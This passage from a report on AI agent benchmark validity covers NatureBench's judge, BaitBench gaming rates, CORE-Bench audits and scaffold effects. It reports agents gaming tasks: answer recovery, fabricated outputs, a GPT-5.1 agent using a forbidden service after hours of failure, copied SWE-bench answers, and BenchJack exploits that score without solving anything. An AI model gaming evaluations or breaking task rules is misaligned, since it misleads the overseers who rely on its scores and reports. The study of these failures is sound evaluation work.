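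| METR, as cited by Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka | Gamed attempts by o3 | 7 of 164 |
| Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka | Final programs that broke one of two data rules | 10 of 312 |
| NIST | Challenges solved with online answers | 3 instances for GPT-5 across 40 tasks |

These figures are not a sound basis for ranking agents or benchmarks, because the studies differ in how much opportunity they give agents to game and in how they measure gaming. Claude Opus 4.6 gamed 76.1% of its BaitBench runs and 14% of its PostTrainBench runs, but NatureBench's judge found no gaming in any of the model's 90 runs there. Every BaitBench task contains a shortcut by design, whereas the NatureBench team tried to remove the ones it found. Studies that count attempts will also report more gaming than those that count only final solutions, and more careful audits find more of it. Instructions, time limits and effort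 differ too, as Kimi K2.5's unused runs show.

### NatureBench's validity judge

*NatureBench* names five behaviours that its validity judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, looks for, with little further explanation. Their plain meanings are:

- **Output fabrication:** the agent makes up its predictions.
- **Rule substitution for learning:** it writes rules where it should have trained a model.
- **Answer recovery:** it extracts the answers, for example from the inputs.
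- **Feedback gaming:** it uses the returned scores to work out the answers.
- **Training bypass:** it skips training that the task requires.

The published rates imply that the judge rejected 34 of about 1,060 scored runs by the twelve models. GPT-5.5 had 13 rejections, and GPT-5.4 and MiniMax-M2.7 had five each. Five models had none, including both versions of Claude Opus. *NatureBench* calls the two Opus agents the cleanest and concludes that their unmatched tasks reflect real shortfalls in performance.

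That conclusion assumes that the judge rarely misses invalid runs, but *NatureBench* reports no error rate for it. Suppose the judge catches 80% of invalid runs and never rejects a valid one. Its 13 rejections for GPT-5.5 would then imply about 16 invalid runs (13 ÷ 0.8), about three of which it missed. If all three had matched the published result, discounting those matches would lower GPT-5.5's match rate by 3.3 percentage points (3 ÷ 90), from 44.4% to 41.1%.

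Under the same assumption, zero rejections would suggest that Claude Opus 4.7 had few, if any, invalid runs. If it had two, the chance of the judge missing both would be 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. This calculation treats each miss as independent, but if the judge doesn't recognise a certain kind of shortcut, it could miss every example of it.

Mistaken rejections would lower scores. Even if all 34 rejections were wrong, the judge would have rejected only about 3% of valid runs overall. At that rate, GPT-5.5 would have lost about three valid runs. If those three had matched the published results, it would tie Opus 4.7 at 43 tasks. The judge's error rate could also differ between models.

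### How far to trust an AI judge

The judge belongs to the same model family as the two Opus agents, so it might favour them. Prasad and colleagues tested for such favouritism in BaitBench, where Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 judged agents from their own and other families. The estimated effect was 0.8 percentage points for the Claude judge and 2.5 points in the opposite direction for the GPT judge, and neither was statistically distinguishable from zero. This offers some reassurance about NatureBench, although its judge is a different Claude model and assesses different evidence.

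The two BaitBench judges agreed on 93.6% of runs, with a kappa of 0.87 (1 is perfect agreement). A third judge, GLM-5.2, whose model family had no agent in the test, agreed with them about as well. These are good results, but the judges had an advantage over NatureBench's judge because they saw each solution's score on hidden data, where gamed solutions typically did far worse than on the public test. On the coin-flip task, where the evidence was less clear, the kappa fell to 0.52. One judge marked 11.7% of those runs as gamed and the other marked 21.0%.

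Agreement also doesn't rule out a shared mistake. Prasad and colleagues checked their judges against human annotations, which is better evidence. Rank and colleagues acknowledge that their judge may err in both directions but give no error rates. Atinafu and Cohen report no false alarms in 960 control runs, but this was an easy test because the control agent made no changes to the code. Honest agents that rewrite a lot of the code would be a harder test.

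Automatic tracing of the delivered programs has similar limits. In the flight-delay study, the tracing tool looked for evaluation labels that reached a model's training and for features computed from the data being scored. The researchers then read every hit and cleared seven, four of which were plain tracing errors. They published the reason for each verdict so others can dispute it.

The most useful check of NatureBench's judge would be to give it known examples of gaming mixed with honest runs and see which ones it rejects. People could also read accepted runs, but they would have to read many. If three of GPT-5.5's 76 accepted runs were invalid, a reviewer who checked ten at random would have a 35% chance of seeing at least one. NIST makes the same point about rare cheating and recommends using AI tools to search more runs.

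### Warnings, locked scorers and scoring rules

Telling agents not to cheat has an uneven effect. In BaitBench, the warning lowered the average gaming rate by 6.2 percentage points. GPT-5.4's rate fell by 24.4 points, while most of the other agents showed no significant change. Asking agents to assess the validity of each experiment as they logged it did not reduce gaming, which occurred in 56.3% of runs with this request and 55.6% of runs without it.

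A more specific ban may work better. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka describe a study by Chen and colleagues (2026) in which users kept pressing agents to raise a public score. Telling agents explicitly not to use the public labels mostly ended the exploitation. The results may differ because Chen's agents had a single named act to avoid, while BaitBench's had to recognise a shortcut from a general list, but nobody has tested this directly.

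Agents can also lose track of a rule. About two and a half hours into one PostTrainBench run, GPT-5.1 Codex Max acknowledged that it wasn't allowed to generate training data with OpenAI's paid service. After several more hours of failed training, it used the service for this anyway. Rank and colleagues think the rule had probably dropped out of the model's context window. Repeating important rules during a long run might help, but blocking the use of the service to generate training data would be safer.

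Isolating the scorer is more dependable because it doesn't rely on the agent's cooperation. When Atinafu and Cohen took the score from a clean copy of the program outside the agent's workspace, tampering could no longer affect it. This increased the median running time by about 25 to 31% for ordinary agents and about 2% for the control agent, which changed nothing. The percentage increase would probably be smaller in long training runs, where scoring takes little of the total time.

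Keeping the scorer and answers outside the agent's container, as NatureBench does, protects against both kinds of attack that Atinafu and Cohen measured, but not against shortcuts in the data. BaitBench agents couldn't edit their scorer either, and they still gamed more than half of their runs.

Scoring the final solution on hidden data that lacks the shortcut deals with many of those cases. On BaitBench's two prediction tasks, the median increase in error from the public to the hidden data was 1.005 for gamed solutions and 0.012 for the others. A benchmark that counted only the hidden score would not have rewarded the shortcut. Hidden scoring works only if the benchmark's makers know what to remove from the data, and it wouldn't have caught the flight-delay agents whose extra training data led to real improvements. Catching those agents required checking whether they had followed the rules,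 as well as how they scored.

### What a gamed run should count as

Once a judge has rejected a run, the benchmark makers still have to decide what to do with it. NatureBench treats it as a failure. PostTrainBench gives it the score of the untrained model, as if the agent had done nothing. Other options are to leave the run out or to count its score and report the gaming separately. The choice can change which agent comes first:

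| Treatment of rejected runs | GPT-5.5 match rate | Claude Opus 4.7 match rate |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 40 of 90 (44.4%) | 43 of 90 (47.8%) |
| Leave them out | 40 of 77 (51.9%) | 43 of 90 (47.8%) |
| Accept their scores | 40 to 53 of 90 (44.4 to 58.9%) | 43 of 90 (47.8%) |

The last figure for GPT-5.5 is a range because *NatureBench* doesn't say how many of the 13 rejected runs had reached the published result.

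Leaving out rejected runs is hard to justify, because agents may be more likely to game tasks they can't solve, as in the PostTrainBench run where the agent broke a rule after hours of failure. The remaining tasks would then be easier than the full set, and 51.9% would overstate GPT-5.5's ability. Two agents would also no longer be scored on the same tasks.

Counting a gamed run as a failure is a fair way to measure how often an agent delivers a valid result that reaches the published one. As with copied solutions, it can understate what the agent could have done, and a rerun without the shortcut would give a better estimate. NatureBench could also have its judge assess each submission separately and keep the best valid one, since a run with many valid submissions may include only one that is gamed. But an agent would then face no penalty for trying to cheat, which would be a bad incentive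 if developers used the benchmark for training.

The way a benchmark combines its scores determines how much a few gamed runs matter. The ten rule-breaking flight-delay runs were 3% of the total, but they included the seven highest scores. Excluding them lowered the best AUC from 0.829 to 0.770 but barely changed the differences between the average scores for each agent and model. Benchmarks that report the best of many attempts therefore need the strictest checks for rule-breaking.

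The best default is to count gamed runs as failures in the main score and report their number beside it. A second score that accepts them would show how much the result depends on the judge's verdicts. The count also helps anyone who plans to leave an agent unsupervised, because they need to know how often it games the task as well as how often it succeeds.

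## How audits find flaws and measure what they change

Counts of gamed runs include only the kinds of gaming that researchers checked for. Researchers audit the benchmark to find other kinds, as well as mistakes in tasks and scoring. These audits often merge four separate questions: whether a flaw exists, whether agents use it, whether it changes their scores, and whether it changes their ranking.

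The share of tasks with a flaw can be very different from the flaw's effect on scores. Suppose a benchmark's makers accidentally left a file containing the answer within reach on nine of 90 tasks. An agent opens the file on six of them, but could have solved four of those anyway. The flaw is present in 10% of the tasks but raises this agent's score by only two tasks, or 2.2 percentage points. If a rival also gains two tasks, their ranking stays the same. If the rival never opens the file and would otherwise lead by one task, it drops to second place.

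Some flaws make the grader reject correct answers. Agents don't deliberately exploit these flaws, so auditors then check whether any agent gets far enough to encounter them.

### Finding the flaws

Zhu and colleagues applied their checklist to ten popular agent benchmarks. They gave each benchmark a point for every item it satisfied, then ran experiments to confirm the problems they found. Seven had flaws in outcome validity, seven had flaws in task validity, and all ten had limitations in how they reported results. For example, they cite KernelBench, which tests whether agents can write code for graphics processors. It left the correct answers in the processor's memory, where an agent's program could read them.

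*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents BenchJack, a system that automates the search for flaws in benchmarks. A coding agent maps how a benchmark runs and scores submissions, then looks for eight known kinds of weakness, such as a grader that shares a workspace with the agent under test. It also builds a working exploit, which may use only information and actions that a model would have during a real evaluation.

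BenchJack found 219 flaws in ten benchmarks. Its exploits got near-perfect scores on nine of the benchmarks without solving any tasks. On four benchmarks whose basic design was sound, repeated rounds of attack and repair cut the share of exploitable tasks from nearly 100% to under 10%.

These two audits show that flaws are common. BenchJack also shows how much a determined attacker could gain, but its agent was looking for exploits, so the results don't show how often an agent would cheat when asked to do the task. Some of the 219 flaws may be harmless on their own, such as unnecessary internet access. The ten benchmarks cover software, web browsing and general computer use, so the count is weak evidence about benchmarks made from papers.

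The NatureBench team's first calibration round, in which Claude Opus 4.6 attempted the tasks, was also an audit. For each task, the team examined the score, the log of the run and the task's files together. *NatureBench* lists six kinds of defect that this exposed. The examples here are invented, and show how each might appear on the cancer-gene task:

| Defect | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Leaked answers | One input column has values only for known cancer genes |
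| Distorted task | The label is a fixed formula of the inputs, so there is nothing to learn |
| Metric that rewards shortcuts | Labelling every gene "not cancer" scores as well as a real model |
| Inconsistent evaluator or target | The evaluator computes one measure and the published score uses another |
| Pipeline or environment error | A software library that the task needs crashes |
| Missing data | One of the eight networks is not in the package |

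The team repaired or dropped faulty tasks. It also recorded some milder risks and relied on the web ban, the information firewall and the validity judge to contain them. It kept tasks where the agent's low score or timeout was genuine.

Judging by the approximate counts at each stage, this round removed about 25 tasks. The team dropped another 45 after the later reproduction runs, so a single agent's ordinary attempts had missed most of the serious defects. The twelve models in the main experiment ran only on the final 90 tasks, so their results don't show how much the defects would have changed scores or rankings.

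### The re-examination of CORE-Bench

The most informative audit of a paper-based benchmark is *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, by Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues. The team, which includes four of CORE-Bench's five original authors, re-examined that benchmark's 45 test tasks at the hardest level, where an agent has to get a paper's code running and find the right output.

They read the logs of their best agents with Docent, a tool in which a language model checks each log against written instructions. What it looked for depended on the grade:

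- If the grader had marked an answer wrong, Docent checked whether the agent had actually solved the task and given a reasonable answer.
- If the grader had marked it right, Docent checked for mistakes in the reproduction or the final calculation.
- For every task, it checked whether the agent could have taken the answer from a file that existed before the run, or found it by something as simple as counting rows.

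People then read the logs of every failed task and every task that Docent had flagged.

Nadgir and colleagues found errors in 15 tasks and shortcuts in 20. Four tasks had both, so 31 of the 45 had at least one problem. Seven of the errors were in grading. In one kind of grading error, the code wrote an unrounded accuracy to a text file and a rounded one to a figure, and the grader accepted only the figure's value. Four tasks were impossible, for example because a dataset was no longer online, and three had faulty or unclear questions. In the remaining task with an error, the question asked for the highest value on an axis, but the stored answer was the lowest.

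The shortcuts were often simple. One question asked for the label of the blue line in a plot, which an agent could guess from the plotting software's default order of colours. Another asked for a number that the agent could get by counting rows in a supplied file, without reproducing anything.

The team removed 16 tasks, edited 15 and added ten to produce the 39-task CORE-Bench v1.1. They also changed the grader to accept unrounded values and, for a few questions, more than one answer.

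### Why some errors appear only with strong agents

An error that marks correct answers wrong is invisible until an agent gives a correct answer. Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks, and its grader rejects every correct answer on ten of them. If those ten are no harder or easier than the rest, the recorded failures would look like this:

| Tasks the agent really solves | Real failures | Correct answers marked wrong | Share of recorded failures caused by the grader |
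|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 2 | 2% |
| 60 | 40 | 6 | 13% |
| 90 | 10 | 9 | 47% |
| 100 | 0 | 10 | 100% |

A reviewer would have to read about 41 logs of the weakest agent's failures to find each grading error. For the agent that solves 90 tasks, nearly half of the failure logs would contain one.

In 2024, agents on CORE-Bench often failed because they couldn't resolve conflicts between software versions. They rarely got far enough to give an answer that the grader could wrongly reject or to take a shortcut near the end of a task.

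Strong agents also let auditors compare failures. On one task, the benchmark's makers ran the code three times and got the same answer each time. Several agents later failed the task without any obvious mistake. The team then ran the code twice more and found that its answer varied.

Benchmarks where scores are still low may well contain undiscovered errors. The best agent on NatureBench in June 2026 fell short of the published result on 47 of the 90 tasks, and a faulty evaluator or target could have caused some of those failures. Logs from later, stronger agents would make such faults easier to find.

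### Whether agents use the flaws

The 20 shortcuts in CORE-Bench are tasks where an easy route to the answer was open, whether or not agents took it. Agents can also try a shortcut and gain nothing. On one CORE-Bench task, GPT-5.4 found its data folder empty because of broken links. It searched the web for the paper's results instead of repairing the links, submitted a number from the wrong experiment, and failed.

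Wang, Li and colleagues cite the case of IQuest-Coder-V1, a model whose makers claimed a score of 81.4% on SWE-bench. The model had copied roughly a quarter of its correct answers from the project history. Exploiting this flaw raised its score by at most about 20 percentage points, since the model might have solved some of those tasks anyway.

Searching logs for misconduct can also produce false alarms. On some CORE-Bench tasks, agents ran only the code they needed or wrote their own short script, so their runs failed the check for a correct reproduction process. Nadgir and colleagues left those tasks unchanged because the final computation was right, and they decided that the shortcuts did not threaten validity. People also had to remove false flags during the repair of SWE-Bench Pro.

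When cheating is rare, false alarms can outnumber real cases. Suppose 20 of 1,000 runs involve cheating, and an automated detector catches 90% of them but also flags 5% of honest runs. It would flag 18 dishonest runs and 49 honest ones, so about 73% of its flags would be wrong. Auditors therefore need to check flagged runs before counting them as cheating.

### Effects on scores

Zhu and colleagues found that flaws can make estimates of agents' performance wrong by up to 100% in relative terms. For example, if an agent solves 20% of tasks but its benchmark score is 40%, the estimate is 20 percentage points too high, a relative error of 100%. KernelBench overstated how often agents wrote correct code by 31 percentage points, while WebArena, a test of web browsing, overstated performance by 5.2%. Applying the checklist to CVE-Bench, a computer-security benchmark, reduced its overestimate by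 33 points.

CORE-Bench had flaws in more than two-thirds of its tasks, but they don't explain its near-perfect scores. Before the audit, the researcher Nicholas Carlini had come close to a perfect score on the original tasks after correcting a few grading errors by hand. On the corrected version, the top agent, which combined Claude Opus 4.6 with the CORE-Agent scaffold, still solved all 39 tasks. The next group scored 97.4%, missing one task each. (The paper's text counts four agents in this group, but its table of results lists five.)

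One likely reason is that grading errors and impossible tasks lowered scores, while shortcuts could raise them. Strong agents may also have been able to complete the tasks that had shortcuts without using them. An audit that reported only the 31 flawed tasks would have given the impression that the high scores were invalid.

The evidence still has limits. The corrected version includes ten new tasks, so the two sets of scores are not directly comparable. The agents also had full access to the web. People read the logs of all failed tasks but read those of successful tasks only if Docent had flagged them, so they were more likely to find errors that lowered scores than shortcuts that raised them.

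The sample is small too. By the usual formula for a 95% confidence interval (Wilson's), the lower limit for a perfect score is

39 ÷ (39 + 1.96²) ≈ 0.91

The top agent's true success rate on tasks like these could therefore be anywhere from 91 to 100%. Thirty-nine tasks are too few to reliably distinguish an agent that never fails from one that fails one task in 12.

Nadgir and colleagues also tested whether the high scores carried over to other disciplines, using ten tasks from engineering, five from physics, two from economics and two from computer science. Twelve configurations of OpenAI models in the Codex CLI scaffold scored between 84.2 and 100%, and two solved all 19 tasks. This is good evidence that the agents had not merely adapted to the original fields, although a perfect score on 19 tasks has an interval of 83 to 100%.

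The team's selection of these tasks may have raised the scores slightly. They started with 30 tasks, removed 12 and added six, then removed another five after reading the failures in 12 Codex CLI runs. Removing those five was right if they were faulty, but a review of failures alone can find only tasks that unfairly lower scores, not ones that unfairly raise them.

### Effects on rankings

A flaw that changes scores only slightly can change rankings a lot when many agents have similar scores. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier work on SWE-bench Verified, which found that agents could pass with an incorrect repair on 5.2% of the tasks, yet inadequate tests made 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions wrong.

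On the corrected CORE-Bench, the choice of scaffold affects the ranking more than the known flaws seem to. GPT-5.4 scored 51.3% in CORE-Agent and 94.9% in Codex CLI with the same reasoning setting, a difference of nearly 44 points. Comparing it with Claude Opus 4.6 shows how much this matters:

| Scaffold | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| CORE-Agent | 100% | 51.3% |
| OpenCode | 82.1% | 84.6% |
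| The developer's own (Claude Code or Codex CLI) | 92.3% | 94.9% |

Claude Opus 4.6 is far ahead in CORE-Agent and slightly behind in the other two rows. Those two small differences are a single task each and could easily be chance, but the large one would badly mislead anyone who took it as a comparison of the models alone. (GPT-5.4 used a higher reasoning setting in OpenCode than in the other two scaffolds.)

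The logs help explain the difference. Agents succeeded 95.2% of the time when they diagnosed and fixed a fault in the paper's code, but 67.8% when they abandoned the code and rewrote it. They made direct fixes 82% of the time in Codex CLI and 49% in CORE-Agent. GPT-5.4 also read its answer from an image of a plot in 56% of CORE-Agent runs, compared with 1% in Codex CLI. These readings were unreliable when the original code had not run properly.

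Unequal time limits complicate the comparison, since CORE-Agent had five hours per task and the other scaffolds had 45 minutes. In one Claude Code run, Claude Opus 4.6 had already computed the right value when its time ran out. The longer limit may explain some of the gap between the model's scores of 92.3% and 100%, but GPT-5.4 did worst with CORE-Agent, despite the extra time.

Scores on other benchmarks also depend on the scaffold. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that the average reward on τ-bench changes by 0.267 across the scaffolds supplied with the benchmark. In *AppSci-Bench*, Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can build AI agents for business tasks. In the team's own scaffold, Kimi K3 scored 31.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 11.9%. In Codex, GPT-5.5 scored 33.3%, just above Kimi K3's score. The Codex runs did not have the same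 budget limits, so extra computing may partly explain the reversal.

Agents with the same score can succeed on different tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 82.1% on the corrected CORE-Bench with both the CORE-Agent and OpenCode scaffolds, but their outcomes differed on 12 of the 39 tasks. Someone choosing an agent for a particular kind of paper would learn more from the results for each task than from the overall score.

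### What each check can miss

| Check | What it finds well | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial agents | Graders that pass empty or constant answers | Shortcuts that take some skill |
| Known-correct submissions | Graders that reject the stored answer | Wrong stored answers; correct answers in another form; shortcuts |
| Log reading | What agents did, and where the grader disagreed | Faults that no agent has run into; remembered answers |
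| Adversarial search | Openings that agents have not used yet | Mistakes that lower scores; how often agents cheat |
| Independent reruns | Lucky scores and undisclosed settings | Flaws that are present in every run |

Trivial agents take little effort to run and can expose flaws, as the silent agent did by passing 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks. But such an agent would not have found the answers in KernelBench's memory, because reading them takes a purpose-built program.

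Submitting the known answers tests whether the grader accepts them, not whether they are right. The stored answers would have passed on the CORE-Bench question with the highest and lowest values reversed, and on the tasks where the grader wrongly rejected unrounded numbers. NatureBench supplements this check with malformed submissions, which must fail cleanly, and with a simple solver that runs through each task from start to finish.

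Reading logs led to most of the corrections in CORE-Bench, but Nadgir and colleagues say it isn't exhaustive. Auditors have to decide in advance what to look for, and some faults appear only in particular runs. The agents' reported confidence doesn't help auditors choose which logs to read. In repeated runs, five agents passed 93% of the time but reported an average confidence of 32.1%, and none did better than random guessing at telling its correct answers from its incorrect ones.

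An adversarial search can find an exploitable flaw before any agent uses it, but because it optimizes for a high score, it can miss questions that are impossible to answer. Checks that agents write for their own work can also be too easy. Srivastava and colleagues found that 65% of the agent systems their models built reached near-perfect scores on the builder's own tests. With Claude Opus 4.8, the average improvement was 16.9 points on those tests but 3.2 on the hidden tests. These results are a reason for caution about pipelines in which language models both build and check the tasks.

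Independent reruns can show whether a score is repeatable if the people doing them can recreate the original conditions. Nadgir and colleagues found that GPT-5.1's accuracy was about 40% higher in version 0.122 of Codex CLI than in version 0.130.0, where the agent ran only about two-thirds as many commands. A report that named the model and the scaffold but not the scaffold's version would not have been enough to reproduce the result.

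### What benchmark papers disclose

*What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) measures how much papers disclose about their runs. Moghadasi and Ghaderi began the study after finding two reports whose SWE-bench Verified scores differed by about ten points for what was supposedly the same model. The scores came from different scaffolds, and after an afternoon of reading, the researchers still couldn't tell which one to cite.

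One audit gave each paper 0, 0.5 or 1 for its disclosure of five things: the exact benchmark and tasks, the scaffold and environment, the model's settings, the cost, and the reasons for failures. The eight papers on agent benchmarks averaged 0.38, and four papers on older benchmarks without agents averaged 0.66. None of the eight reported what it cost to run the models.

None of the papers fully identified the software environment either. Moghadasi and Ghaderi wanted a digest, a code computed from the environment's contents that changes whenever they change. Some papers gave only a name and tag, which the makers can later attach to a different environment.

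Missing cost information is a better explanation for the agent papers' lower average than the scaffold item, which applies only to those papers. Moghadasi and Ghaderi suggest that this item is part of the reason, but the eight papers averaged 0.44 on it, higher than their overall average, so leaving it out would make the gap slightly larger.

This was a pilot study in which one person scored each paper once, and several scores depended on close judgements. None of the eight benchmarks was built from scientific papers, and PaperBench, which was, does report its costs. The scores measure how much a paper discloses, not the quality of the work, since a careful experiment can have a poor write-up. The pair found omissions but no false statements.

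*RECLAIM* (2026), a benchmark in which agents try to reproduce the claims of machine-learning papers, is much more open. Its team publishes the prompts, model identifiers, grading rules and run records. Anyone can use these to repeat the grading, but they can't recreate the runs turn for turn, because the models' replies vary and the agents work on a live machine. To check the scores themselves, an outside group would have to run the agents again, preferably several times.
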